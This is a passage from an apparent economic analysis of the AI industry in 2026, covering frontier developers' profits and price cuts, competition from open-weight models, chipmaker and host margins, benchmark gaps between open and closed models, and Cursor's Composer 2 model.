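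That increase is realistic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that frontier training costs have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, a figure that Garicano and Saa-Requejo use against the frontier developers. A company's revenue must grow by about 24% a quarter to keep up. Anthropic's revenue is growing at nearly twice that pace, so for now it can afford more expensive models without spending a larger share of its revenue on them. The estimate covers only the training of individual models, though, and a developer must also pay for experiments and failed attempts.

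Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter. The profit was $974 million, well above the $559 million the company had forecast to investors. That is after deducting the quarter's research spending, because US accounting rules generally make companies count research as a cost when they do it. Tully calculates that the business produced about $3.45 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after capital spending.

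One profitable quarter, however, does not yet show that Anthropic can stay profitable while paying for better models. The company lost money again in the third quarter, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that it expected a loss later in the year. Over the first nine months of 2026, its operating loss was about $1.3 billion on $33.2 billion of revenue. That is a great improvement on 2025, when its operating loss exceeded $8 billion on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion (Dina 2026, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*).

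OpenAI is the clearest example of a frontier developer whose revenue has not led to profit. In 2025 it had costs of $34 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to accounts cited in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Its revenue grew by almost half in the third quarter of 2026, helped by new models and aggressive price cuts, but its adjusted loss still increased. Together, Anthropic and OpenAI had $27 billion of revenue in that quarter and an adjusted loss of about $8.4 billion.

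OpenAI's losses don't settle the question either. Landymore notes that the company has focused more on consumers, while Anthropic has led in selling coding tools to companies. Demanding business work may be the more profitable part of the frontier, which would fit Lambert's argument. But businesses now provide more than half of OpenAI's revenue, and it still lost $1.09 for every dollar it took in.

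### How far the EMI comparison goes

Garicano and Saa-Requejo blame EMI's failure with the CT scanner on reinvesting everything in staying ahead, and they think frontier developers may repeat the mistake. They accept that a developer can profit in some periods, but argue that it can't stop spending to enjoy the profit because competitors will catch up as soon as it slows down.

The comparison fits the short life of AI models well. If most revenue comes from models less than six months old, a developer that skipped a generation would save a great deal of money but risk much of its revenue. Developers also face rivals with other large businesses, as EMI did when General Electric entered the market. Google can pay for its models out of other income, and Deutscher reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats Claude Opus 5.5 on several benchmarks.

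The comparison with EMI is weaker in other ways. Competitors cannot take a closed model apart as they did EMI's scanner. Distillation lets them copy some of the model's abilities but, as Lambert argues, not the environments used to train it. Unlike EMI, Anthropic also has much of what it needs to serve its customers, including a popular coding product and sales through large cloud companies.

Anthropic also has far more time to recover from a mistake. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. But it has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing, and must pay much of that whether or not customers arrive. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, estimates that annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to cover such commitments, and thinks demand for products such as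 Claude Code could already be close to its limit. If so, Anthropic could have promised too much money to its suppliers, even if its models stay ahead.

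## The case that chipmakers, hosts and users gain most

The companies that sell Anthropic its computing will earn money from those contracts even if Anthropic never makes a lasting profit. In May 2026 Garicano and Saa-Requejo argued that much of the industry will work this way. They expect hardware suppliers and users to gain more than model developers, because developers have customers who can leave at any time and suppliers who have few competitors.

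### The three theses

The first thesis is that competition will keep model prices low because customers can switch easily. A language model is just as useful to a company no matter who else uses it, unlike Facebook, which is hard to leave because your friends are on it. A company that switches models also keeps the data it needs to adapt the new one.

The second thesis is that hardware suppliers are few and hard to replace. Developers depend on Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories and three memory makers: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies have multi-year contracts for much of this output, so a newcomer can't quickly get the same supply.

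The third thesis is that most organisations have bigger problems than the limits of current models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo give the example of a tax authority that wants to find fraud. Existing models can already review old files and pick out anomalies, but a better model would help only a little, because officials must still justify every adverse decision in law and the taxpayer can appeal. Garicano and Saa-Requejo accept that AI has changed coding, but point out that coding is a small part of the economy.

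### How an open-weight model limits a closed model's price

A firm with its own adapted model can refuse to pay too much for a rented one, and so can any buyer who could use an open-weight model unchanged. Let o be the cost of a task with the open-weight model, including hosting, and v the value to this buyer of the closed model's extra ability. The buyer will accept a price p for the closed model only if

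p ≤ o + v

Above that price, the buyer saves more by switching than it loses in quality. The limit differs between buyers because v does. For example, it would differ between a hypothetical retailer that answers routine emails and a hypothetical engineering firm with difficult design work.

| | Retailer | Engineering firm |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks a month | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Cost of a task with the open-weight model | $0.10 | $0.10 |
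| Value of the closed model's extra ability | $0.05 | $2.00 |
| Highest price it will pay for the closed model | $0.15 | $2.10 |

Suppose the closed model costs $0.05 a task to run and its developer has to charge everyone the same price. At $0.15, the developer would sell to both buyers and make $110,000 a month. At $2.10, it would lose the retailer but make $205,000 from the engineering firm. It would therefore choose the higher price and leave the routine work to the open-weight model.

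In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, an investor predicts that open-weight models will eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. Frontier developers could still do well if that happened. In the example, the engineering firm makes only 9% of the requests but provides all of the developer's profit.

A better open-weight model is a danger to the developer. If one arrived at the same $0.10, the closed model's advantage might shrink to $0.50 for the engineering firm and $0.04 for the retailer. Charging the engineering firm its new limit of $0.60 would then make only $55,000 a month, while selling to both at $0.14 would make $99,000. The developer would cut its price by 93%, and the engineering firm would pay $0.46 less per task than its limit. Economists call this saving, which totals $46,000 a month, consumer surplus.

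A developer can avoid such a drastic cut by selling two models. It could offer the retailer a small, cheap model and keep charging the engineering firm a high price for the strong one, as OpenAI does with Luna and its more expensive models.

The rule gives only the highest price a developer can charge. If another closed developer had an equally good model, competition between the two could push the price well below $2.10 even if there were no open-weight models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo rely on both kinds of competition, so it is hard to tell from a price cut alone which kind caused it.

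### The price cuts of 2026

The savings from using an open-weight model depend on which one a buyer would accept. Garicano and Saa-Requejo find that MiniMax M2.5 costs about 5% as much as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model. The difference is much smaller for models of similar ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that at the start of September the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model and scored three points lower on a widely used index. It cost 30% as much as Anthropic's Fable 5 and scored two points lower.

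Closed models have become much cheaper too. The table uses prices per million tokens from Woolf (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*. Cached text is text the provider has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation, which an agent resends at every step.

| Models compared | Input | Output | Cached text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna (June) and GPT-6 Luna (September) | $1 → $0.10 | $6 → $0.50 | $0.10 → $0.01 |
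| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) and GPT-6.1 Sol (September) | $5 → $2 | $30 → $10 | $0.50 → $0.10 |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) and Opus 5.5 (September) | $5 → $4 | $25 → $20 | $0.50 → $0.20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June) and Fable 5.1 (September) | $10 → $10 | $50 → $50 | $1 → $0.25 |

Woolf thinks cached text accounts for 96–99% of spending on coding agents, which would make Fable 5.1 70–75% cheaper to use than Fable 5. That estimate of the saving is probably too high. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs around 40% less to run than Opus 5 (Nolan, 2026, *What AI slowdown?*). If both Opus models use the same number of tokens, the price changes add up to a 40% saving only if cached text makes up about half the bill. At that share, the saving on Fable would be a little under 40%.

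Anthropic says that Opus 5.5 performs as well as Fable 5.1, and it launched Opus 5.5 three weeks later at 40% of Fable's input and output prices. Fable's main prices didn't fall, but customers who could wait three weeks did not have to pay its premium.

Ara Kharazian, an economist at Ramp, told Nolan that OpenAI and Anthropic are in a price war that reduces their ability to profit from AI. Woolf cites data from Vercel, whose service passes companies' requests to many models, showing that total spending rose even as the cost per token fell to 43% of its April level. Customers must have been using more than twice as many tokens.

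### What caused the cuts

Several reports link the price cuts to open-weight models. In June, 财新网's *AI巨头出现“降价潮” AI应用或向更低成本模式转变* (2026) described companies that were unhappy with their AI bills and moving to cheaper models, some of them Chinese. Stenlund's *Priskrig mellan ChatGPT och Anthropic* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Anthropic were cutting prices as DeepSeek and Moonshot won business customers in the United States and Europe. Speakers at a conference covered in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control* said that open models and cheaper closed ones were both helping companies control costs. These reports show that the price cuts coincided with the growing use of open models, but not that one caused the other.

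A chart that OpenAI published when it cut Luna's price by 80% in July is better evidence. It plots models' quality against their cost per task, and Woolf points out that at the old price Luna would have lost to the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro. Under the price-ceiling rule, the deepest cuts should also be on models that do easy work, where open-weight models are good enough. Luna's prices fell by 90% or more between June and September, much further than those of the stronger models.

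The September cuts have other plausible explanations. OpenAI and Anthropic announced new, cheaper models within hours of each other on 22 September, and Woolf describes their price changes as tit-for-tat. Both companies told customers they were passing on savings from more efficient models. Lower costs explain how they could afford the cuts, but competition probably affected how much of the savings they passed on. Mills (2026) adds in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier* that AI companies have long lowered the prices of older models and released smaller, cheaper versions of new ones.

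Changes in the price of open-weight models don't explain the September cuts very well either. On 16 August DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, which Mozilla calls the first list-price rise for an open model. That should have let closed developers charge more, but five weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol at half its predecessor's promotional price. DeepSeek had also released a better small model in September, which would have pushed closed models' prices down, so the timing doesn't show whether open-weight competition caused the cuts.

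Open-weight models were probably the main reason for the July price cut to Luna, while competition between OpenAI and Anthropic better explains the September cuts. Customers gain in both cases. But if the two companies stopped undercutting each other, open-weight models would protect buyers with routine work far better than they would protect buyers who need the strongest model.

### Chipmakers' profits

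Falling model prices do not hurt chipmakers if customers respond by using more computing. Mills reports that Morgan Stanley expects competition from Chinese models to increase demand for computing by attracting customers who could not afford AI before. According to Axios, Nvidia also hopes to increase demand with its own open-weight Nemotron models.

The recent profits of Nvidia and TSMC support the second thesis. In the table, Nvidia's figures come from results it published in November, and TSMC's come from *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026). *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (Tunguz, 2026) provides the figures for CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out.

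| Latest quarter, 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit as a share of revenue | Net profit as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia (to 25 October) | $115.8 billion | 67% | 56% |
| TSMC (to 30 September) | $46.7 billion | 59% | 51% |
| CoreWeave (to 30 September) | $3.7 billion | 6% | −19% |

Nvidia's net profit of $65.3 billion was more than twice the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI in roughly the same period.

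TSMC's scarcest product is capacity on its 3-nanometre process. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which AI chips used 9% of that capacity in 2025 and would use 60% in 2026 and 90% in 2027. TSMC can't fix the shortage quickly. It has announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan to meet strong demand, but 张 reports in *台积电法说会* that production will start only in the first half of 2028.

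With so many buyers, Nvidia and TSMC could charge even more. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think the two companies ration supply at moderate prices because they want the market to grow and bring in more revenue later. Some of the profit from the shortage therefore goes to companies that already have chips. CoreWeave told investors that it was selling some capacity for more than $40 million per megawatt a year, over four times its average of about $9 million. Anthropic has paid as much as $13 an hour to rent a single chip short-term.

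These profits also depend on continued growth. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% next quarter, and its commitments to suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). If customers cut their orders, Nvidia would still have to pay for much of that supply.

### Hosts that can all run the same model

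Specialist hosts such as Fireworks, Baseten and Together AI mostly rent chips from cloud companies and run open-weight models on them for customers. Tunguz estimates how much each layer earns by converting all prices into dollars per watt of computing capacity per year. The figures imply that customers pay about $25, of which the application company keeps $10, the model host $6, the cloud company $7, and the data-centre owner and power supplier about $2 between them.

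This is a rough model, and the application company's $10 is an assumption. The split also gives nothing to chipmakers, because it counts the cloud company's share before the cost of its chips. At the cloud company CoreWeave, earnings before depreciation, interest and some other costs were 62% of revenue in the third quarter. But depreciation, which spreads the cost of chips and other equipment over their useful life, was $1.89 billion on revenue of $3.66 billion, and interest was another $846 million. If depreciation were the same share of revenue in Tunguz's split, the cloud company's $7 would fall to about $2.35 before interest.

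The model host's $6 is also at risk. The host pays the cloud company $9 and charges $15, but CoreWeave says new four- and five-year contracts are moving towards $20 to $25. A host that had to pay $20 would lose money unless it raised its prices, and renting a closed model might then be cheaper for an application company. Hosts are already struggling to find enough capacity, and The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that some have started buying chips instead of leasing them.

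Competition makes it harder for hosts to pass on higher costs. They can all download the same weights, so if two offer the same model at the same speed, customers will choose the cheaper one. A host can still earn more by running the model more efficiently. Together AI's *Polymorphic Inference*, for example, describes a system in which AI agents keep adjusting the software that runs a model as chips and customer traffic change. A host that needs 20% less computing can match its rivals' prices and keep the savings, at least until they catch up.

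Hosts are more likely to keep customers who train their own versions of a model than customers who use a standard one. Nexithon Technologies' *Fireworks AI Wants $40 Billion. Its Last Revenue Number Is From July* (2026) reports that more than 95% of the tokens Fireworks serves come from custom work. A customer that trains, tests and runs its own version on one platform has more to move if it leaves, although it can usually take its weights elsewhere.

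Revenue at the hosts is growing fast. Fireworks' revenue passed $1 billion a year in July, while it was serving over 40 trillion tokens a day, according to 何 (2026), in *AI基礎設施新創獲15億美元巨額融資 估值衝上175億美元*. That is about seven cents per million tokens, which leaves little room for waste. Faisal (2026) reports in *Baseten Raises $3 Billion at $30 Billion Valuation* that Baseten's recurring revenue tripled between June and December, when it raised $3 billion at a valuation of up to $30 billion. Its customers from a year earlier now spend more than four times as much, according to TrustList's *Baseten raises $3bn Series G at $30bn to run companies' own models*. Investors clearly expect large profits, but growth and valuations do not show that the hosts are profitable.

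Suppliers are also moving into the hosts' business. CoreWeave paid $1.03 billion for Weights & Biases, which makes tools for training and testing models. Nebius, a CoreWeave competitor, has spent over $1 billion in 2026 on companies that help customers run models. Nvidia has invested in Fireworks and Baseten and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site where many developers download open-weight models. If model hosting becomes very profitable, companies that own or make chips may get much of the benefit.

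### Whether users gain

Users gain from cheap models only if they can do something useful with them. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare AI with electronic health records, on which the US government spent $27 billion under a law passed in 2009. More than a decade later, physicians spend about half their day on those records and about a quarter of it with patients. The example supports the thesis that technology is rarely the main obstacle, but also shows that users may gain very little from technology they have paid for. The same could happen with AI. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite the Stanford AI Index for 2026, which puts the use of AI agents below 10% in nearly all business functions.

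Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers gives the third thesis some support. When asked about the difficulties of using open models, 27% named the cost of computing, 26% security, privacy or compliance, and 24% maintenance. Only 17% said that the models were not good enough. But most of these problems are technical, whereas Garicano and Saa-Requejo are more concerned with laws, workflows and internal resistance.

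The exception for coding may also matter more than Garicano and Saa-Requejo suggest. Coding is a small part of the economy but a large part of what companies now buy from Anthropic. A frontier developer could make good profits from a few such fields even if most organisations had no use for its best model.

### Why customers may not switch

Woolf writes that a developer can change models by changing one setting in a coding tool such as OpenCode. Together AI's *The Open Source AI Stack* claims that a firm can swap models in minutes if it keeps the model separate from its harness and other tools. Together AI sells hosting for open models, so it has an interest in making this look easy. Mozilla found that developers get open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and attributes the gap to the tools for running them, not the models' ability. Closed models also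 tend to come with the security and privacy certifications that large customers require.

The price-ceiling rule can include the cost of switching. If a change of model costs s and the buyer expects to do n tasks before it changes again, the rule becomes

p ≤ o + v + s/n

Suppose a switch costs $60,000 and the buyer changes models every six months. This raises the limit by one cent a task for the retailer in the earlier example, ten cents for the engineering firm, and $2 for a small firm with 5,000 tasks a month. Switching costs therefore protect a developer least against its heaviest users. The difference between large and small buyers is probably smaller in practice, because a large company has more people to retrain and more systems to test.

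Agent products may be harder to leave than the models inside them. Staff who use Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex every day get used to the product and connect it to their files and tools. Competitors are trying to weaken this advantage. Axios reports that SpaceXAI, for example, has released the software behind its coding agent, Grok Build.

Such products could also help developers learn from customers, because a developer that sells its own coding agent may see more of the customers' work if its contracts allow that.

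Frontier developers can also increase their share of the money by selling finished applications. In Tunguz's split, a company that ran its own model and sold the finished product would keep both the application's $10 and the host's $6, before paying for research and training. Its customers would then compare whole products, so the price of an open-weight model would matter less. But many organisations would still have to change how they work. OpenAI could sell the tax authority software that finds suspicious returns and drafts the decisions, but the authority would still have to defend those decisions on appeal.

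## How far open models trail, and on which work the gap costs money

A frontier developer can charge a premium only for work that its model does noticeably better than an open-weight one. In 2026, researchers estimated that the best open-weight models were from about two to eight months behind the best closed ones. The estimates differ mainly because researchers tested different skills and counted the months differently. A lag of a few months costs some buyers a lot of money and others almost nothing.

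### How points become months

Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It measures the lag on a given day as the time since the best closed model last scored no higher than that day's best open-weight model. From January to late May 2026, the lag averaged four months, and the best open-weight model scored 8 points lower than the best closed one. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a gap of 7 points.

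An open model's gap to the frontier can change at a different rate in points than in months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scores 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November, scores 153.5, so Kimi was at least five months behind. OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, was about 6 points ahead of Kimi. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to nearly 8 points, although the lag in time had grown by only three days.

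Epoch's four-month average understates how far open models trail. Epoch resamples its benchmark results to see how uncertain the scores are, and counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. If Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag would be six months. Epoch adds that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. Both would make the true gap larger.

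Over a longer period, the relationship is roughly

gap in points = lag in months × points gained per month

If closed models gain one point a month, an open-weight model that is six months behind trails by six points. If progress doubles to two points a month, the same lag means a gap of 12 points. Faster progress can therefore widen the gap in ability even when the lag in time stays the same. The gap in points matters more to a buyer choosing a model today, while the lag in months matters more to a firm that can wait until an open-weight model can do the job.

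Mozilla estimated in September that open models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, measured by the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate in tests by the evaluation group METR. For closed models this length doubled every 5.5 months, so they could do tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models could. If it had doubled every three months, the same lag would have meant tasks about 2.8 times as long.

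Mozilla also found that task length was doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. Forecasts like that have a poor record. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a trend line through one popular index and found the lag would reach zero on that date. Dborin didn't believe the forecast, because the average lag across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed just under five months throughout.

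### The lag in December 2026

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the leading closed models on 3 December. It scored 337 on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level three months earlier, and the newest closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

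Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. Measurements taken just after a big release therefore favor open models. Mozilla, for example, found a gap of only 5 points on Epoch's index on 1 September, a few weeks after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.

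Raschka's figures for earlier releases show no clear trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days in 2025 and Kimi K3 95 days in 2026. The lag in time doesn't so far support Lambert's forecast that closed models will pull further ahead, but the gap in points may. Closed models reached Ergo's 323 in early June and Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337 at the start of September. They gained about 14 points in those 12 weeks and about 31 in the next 13. These figures are rough, because the closed models may have scored slightly above the levels Raschka was looking for, but they suggest that a three-month lag now means a larger gap in ability than it did in the summer.

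SemiAnalysis thinks the gap moves in cycles. Its *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. A frontier developer starts each era by jumping ahead with a new method, which others then work out and copy, partly through distillation. By the firm's measurements, open models have matched each era's first closed model in half the time it took in the previous era. The lag behind the current leader can still stay the same, because closed developers keep releasing better models during each era. The firm also chose different benchmarks for each era, partly by taste.

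### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

People who think the gap is wider than these indexes suggest often point to a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body. DeepSeek reported that its open-weight model V4 Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April and found that it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

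CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields and committed to the list beforehand, so it couldn't pick benchmarks that made DeepSeek look bad. Two were not public, which makes it much less likely that a developer had trained its model on the questions. CAISI ran V4 Pro on rented chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. The table gives six of the nine results.

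| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Fixing bugs in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
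| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |

DeepSeek nearly matched the closed models on the well-known exams but fell far behind on the last three tests. Its developers may have tuned it to the public benchmarks, as Epoch suspects open-weight developers generally do. Tuning can't fully explain the gap, though, because the cybersecurity challenges come from a public platform. DeepSeek may also be worse at long or unfamiliar tasks.

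To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method that examiners use to compare students who sit papers of different difficulty. It gives each model i an ability θ and each task j a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

On CAISI's ability scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 13 times DeepSeek's. On tasks that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance.

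The eight-month estimate is still wrong for many buyers. CAISI weighted its five fields equally, so two fifths of the result came from cybersecurity and abstract puzzles, which a company that sells customer service doesn't need. CAISI also gave every model the same plain harness and token limit in the agent tests, whereas a product company would build a better harness for the model it chose.

CAISI (2026) found a smaller gap in its next test. In July, it judged that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an Artificial Analysis index and put the same model 3.4 months behind, so the choice of tests alone nearly doubled the estimate.

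CAISI compared DeepSeek's costs with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found of similar ability and price. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of the seven tests where CAISI could compare costs, but its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. A firm that can accept DeepSeek's level of ability may therefore save little by choosing it over a small closed model.

### Why one average misleads

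The lag depends on the kind of work. On cybersecurity, Epoch found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). Open models were also about seven months behind at reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*).

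On some commercial work there is almost no gap. Mozilla reports that Kimi K3 entered a ranking for website code in first place, and scored 88.3 against 88.8 for OpenAI's Sol on tasks in a computer terminal. But on professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points. Under the usual Elo formula, graders would prefer Fable's work about 63% of the time. The biggest difference was in finding several facts in a very long text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. Model makers ran many of the tests behind these comparisons.

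Small differences in accuracy per step compound over long jobs. If a closed model gets 99% of steps right and an open-weight model gets 97%, the closed model will finish a fifty-step job without a mistake 61% of the time (0.99^50) and the open-weight model 22% of the time (0.97^50).

Whether that costs money depends on how easily the customer can check the work. A customer who repeats a job until it succeeds will pay, on average,

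(m + k) / q

for each finished job, where m is the model's cost for one attempt, k is the cost of checking it and q is the chance of success. Suppose each step costs $0.10 with the closed model and $0.02 with the open-weight one.

| Invented job | Cost with the closed model | Cost with the open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty steps, free automatic check | $8.26 | $4.59 |
| Fifty steps, each check takes $25 of an engineer's time | $49.59 | $119.23 |
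| One step, free automatic check | $0.10 | $0.02 |

If software can check the long job for free, the open-weight model is cheaper, even though it needs four to five attempts on average. Once a check costs more than about $1.25, the closed model is cheaper. On the one-step job, a check would have to cost nearly $4 before the closed model became cheaper. A firm with a million such jobs a month would save about $80,000 with the open-weight model. Much of the work that adapting firms do is of this kind.

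The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. But a weaker model may make the same mistake every time, and then more attempts won't help, however cheap they are.

A joint British and American test in July compared Kimi K3 with closed models on a long task, breaking into a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi reached step 17 on average, while the best closed models reached step 28.5. Kimi completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, and the two best closed models did so in six and seven.

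If all 32 steps were equally hard, those completion rates would mean that Kimi got about 93% of steps right and the best closed models nearly 99%. The steps were not equally hard, and ten attempts is a small sample. Still, on a job this long, a difference of about six points per step is enough to separate a model that usually finishes from one that rarely does.

### Tokens, firms and spending

Open-weight models handled 56% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in August, up from less than 10% in December 2025, but accounted for only 14% of estimated spending, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*. A token from a closed model cost 7.8 times as much on average as one from an open-weight model. This fits well with the idea that open-weight models are good enough for short, frequent jobs but not for the hardest ones.

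Open-weight models are just as prominent on OpenRouter, where Mozilla counted eight of them among the ten most used models in August. But both services attract developers who want to switch between models, and those developers probably care more about price than most companies do. Companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic don't appear in the data. OpenRouter is also fairly small. Its *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that it handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November. The host Fireworks was already serving more than that each week in the summer.

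Tokens are also a poor measure of useful work because agents resend so much text. Agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens by November, up from 19% a year earlier.

The software company Databricks has data on more conventional businesses. Its index covers more than 10,000 organisations that use its gateway, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that open-weight models' share of their tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Databricks also estimates how spending divides between models, but it uses list prices, so its figures don't include the discounts large customers negotiate.

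Buyers and advisers who spoke to Kulp in August were more cautious. Scott Likens of the consulting firm PwC said clients were very interested in open-weight models, but added, "I don't see it at scale at this point." The software company SmartBear was still testing whether open-weight models would save money, and Smartsheet, which sells work-management software, mostly used models from Anthropic and Amazon. Kulp found that open-weight models were more popular in heavily regulated industries, where companies often want to keep data on their own machines.

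These interviews took place before most of the rise that Databricks measured, which explains part of the difference. They also describe the typical company, while token counts mostly reflect the heaviest users, and the two can differ widely. In Ramp's spending data, the median American business spends about $16 per employee a month on AI, while the top 1% spend a median of $10,200 (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*). That 1% provides 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses on Ramp. If use of open-weight models is anywhere near as concentrated, a few hundred companies could account for most of the tokens while nearly everyone else is still experimenting.

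Ramp's data also show that most of the money still goes to the strongest models. Anthropic's Opus and Fable and OpenAI's Sol and Astra took 69.5% of spending in October, slightly more than in September. The other 30.5% includes both open-weight models and all the cheaper closed ones. Ramp may undercount open-weight models, though, because a firm that runs its own model on rented chips probably records the bill as cloud computing.

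Engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department, which helps explain why the strongest models do so well. But their spending has fallen since the summer, while the share from customer service and support rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. Kharazian expects customer service and support teams to choose cheaper and faster models.

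## Cursor's coding models: what adaptation added and why the firm moved on

Coding is a difficult market for an adapted open-weight model because engineering teams prefer the strongest models. Cursor, the coding assistant from the startup Anysphere, entered this market in March 2026 with a model it had trained from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The model came close to the best closed models and cost much less. But two months later Cursor was training a model from scratch, and by August SpaceX owned the company.

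### Buying from competitors

Cursor began as a code editor that gave programmers access to other companies' models. By March it had more than a million daily users and about 50,000 business customers, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). It was also buying models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which sold their own coding agents to the same programmers.

A supplier in that position can undercut its customer. Cursor reportedly estimated that a $200-a-month Claude Code subscriber could use about $5,000 worth of computing. Cursor had to pay for every token, so it could not match that offer without losing money. Presumably only a very heavy user would reach $5,000, and most subscribers would use far less. Still, Cursor was already losing money on its consumer subscriptions and relied on business contracts.

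Cursor's own models offered a way out. It released the first, Composer 1, in late 2025. Composer 1.5 followed in February 2026, after what Cursor describes as a more than twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning. VentureBeat gives its price as $3.50 per million input tokens and $17.50 per million output tokens, more than OpenAI charged for GPT-5.4. Composer 2, launched on 19 March, cost about 86% less than Composer 1.5.

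### How Cursor trained Composer 2

Cursor's research team explains the method in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). To choose a base model, the team tested candidates on programming knowledge, tracking a program's state and predicting Cursor's own code. It picked Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion for each token, so it costs less to run than its size suggests.

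The first stage was continued pretraining on a large dataset that was mostly code. Cursor did most of this on passages of 32,000 tokens, then a shorter round on passages of 256,000 so that the model could handle large codebases, and finished with a small amount of training on coding tasks. It measured the model's loss, or how badly the model predicts the next token, on Cursor's internal code. The loss fell by roughly the same amount with each doubling of training.

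Cursor tested whether a lower loss made the later training work better, since predicting code well is not the same as fixing a bug. It gave three versions of Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a much smaller open-weight model, a small, medium or large amount of continued pretraining. All three then went through the same brief training on examples and the same reinforcement learning. The versions with lower loss earned higher rewards after the same number of steps.

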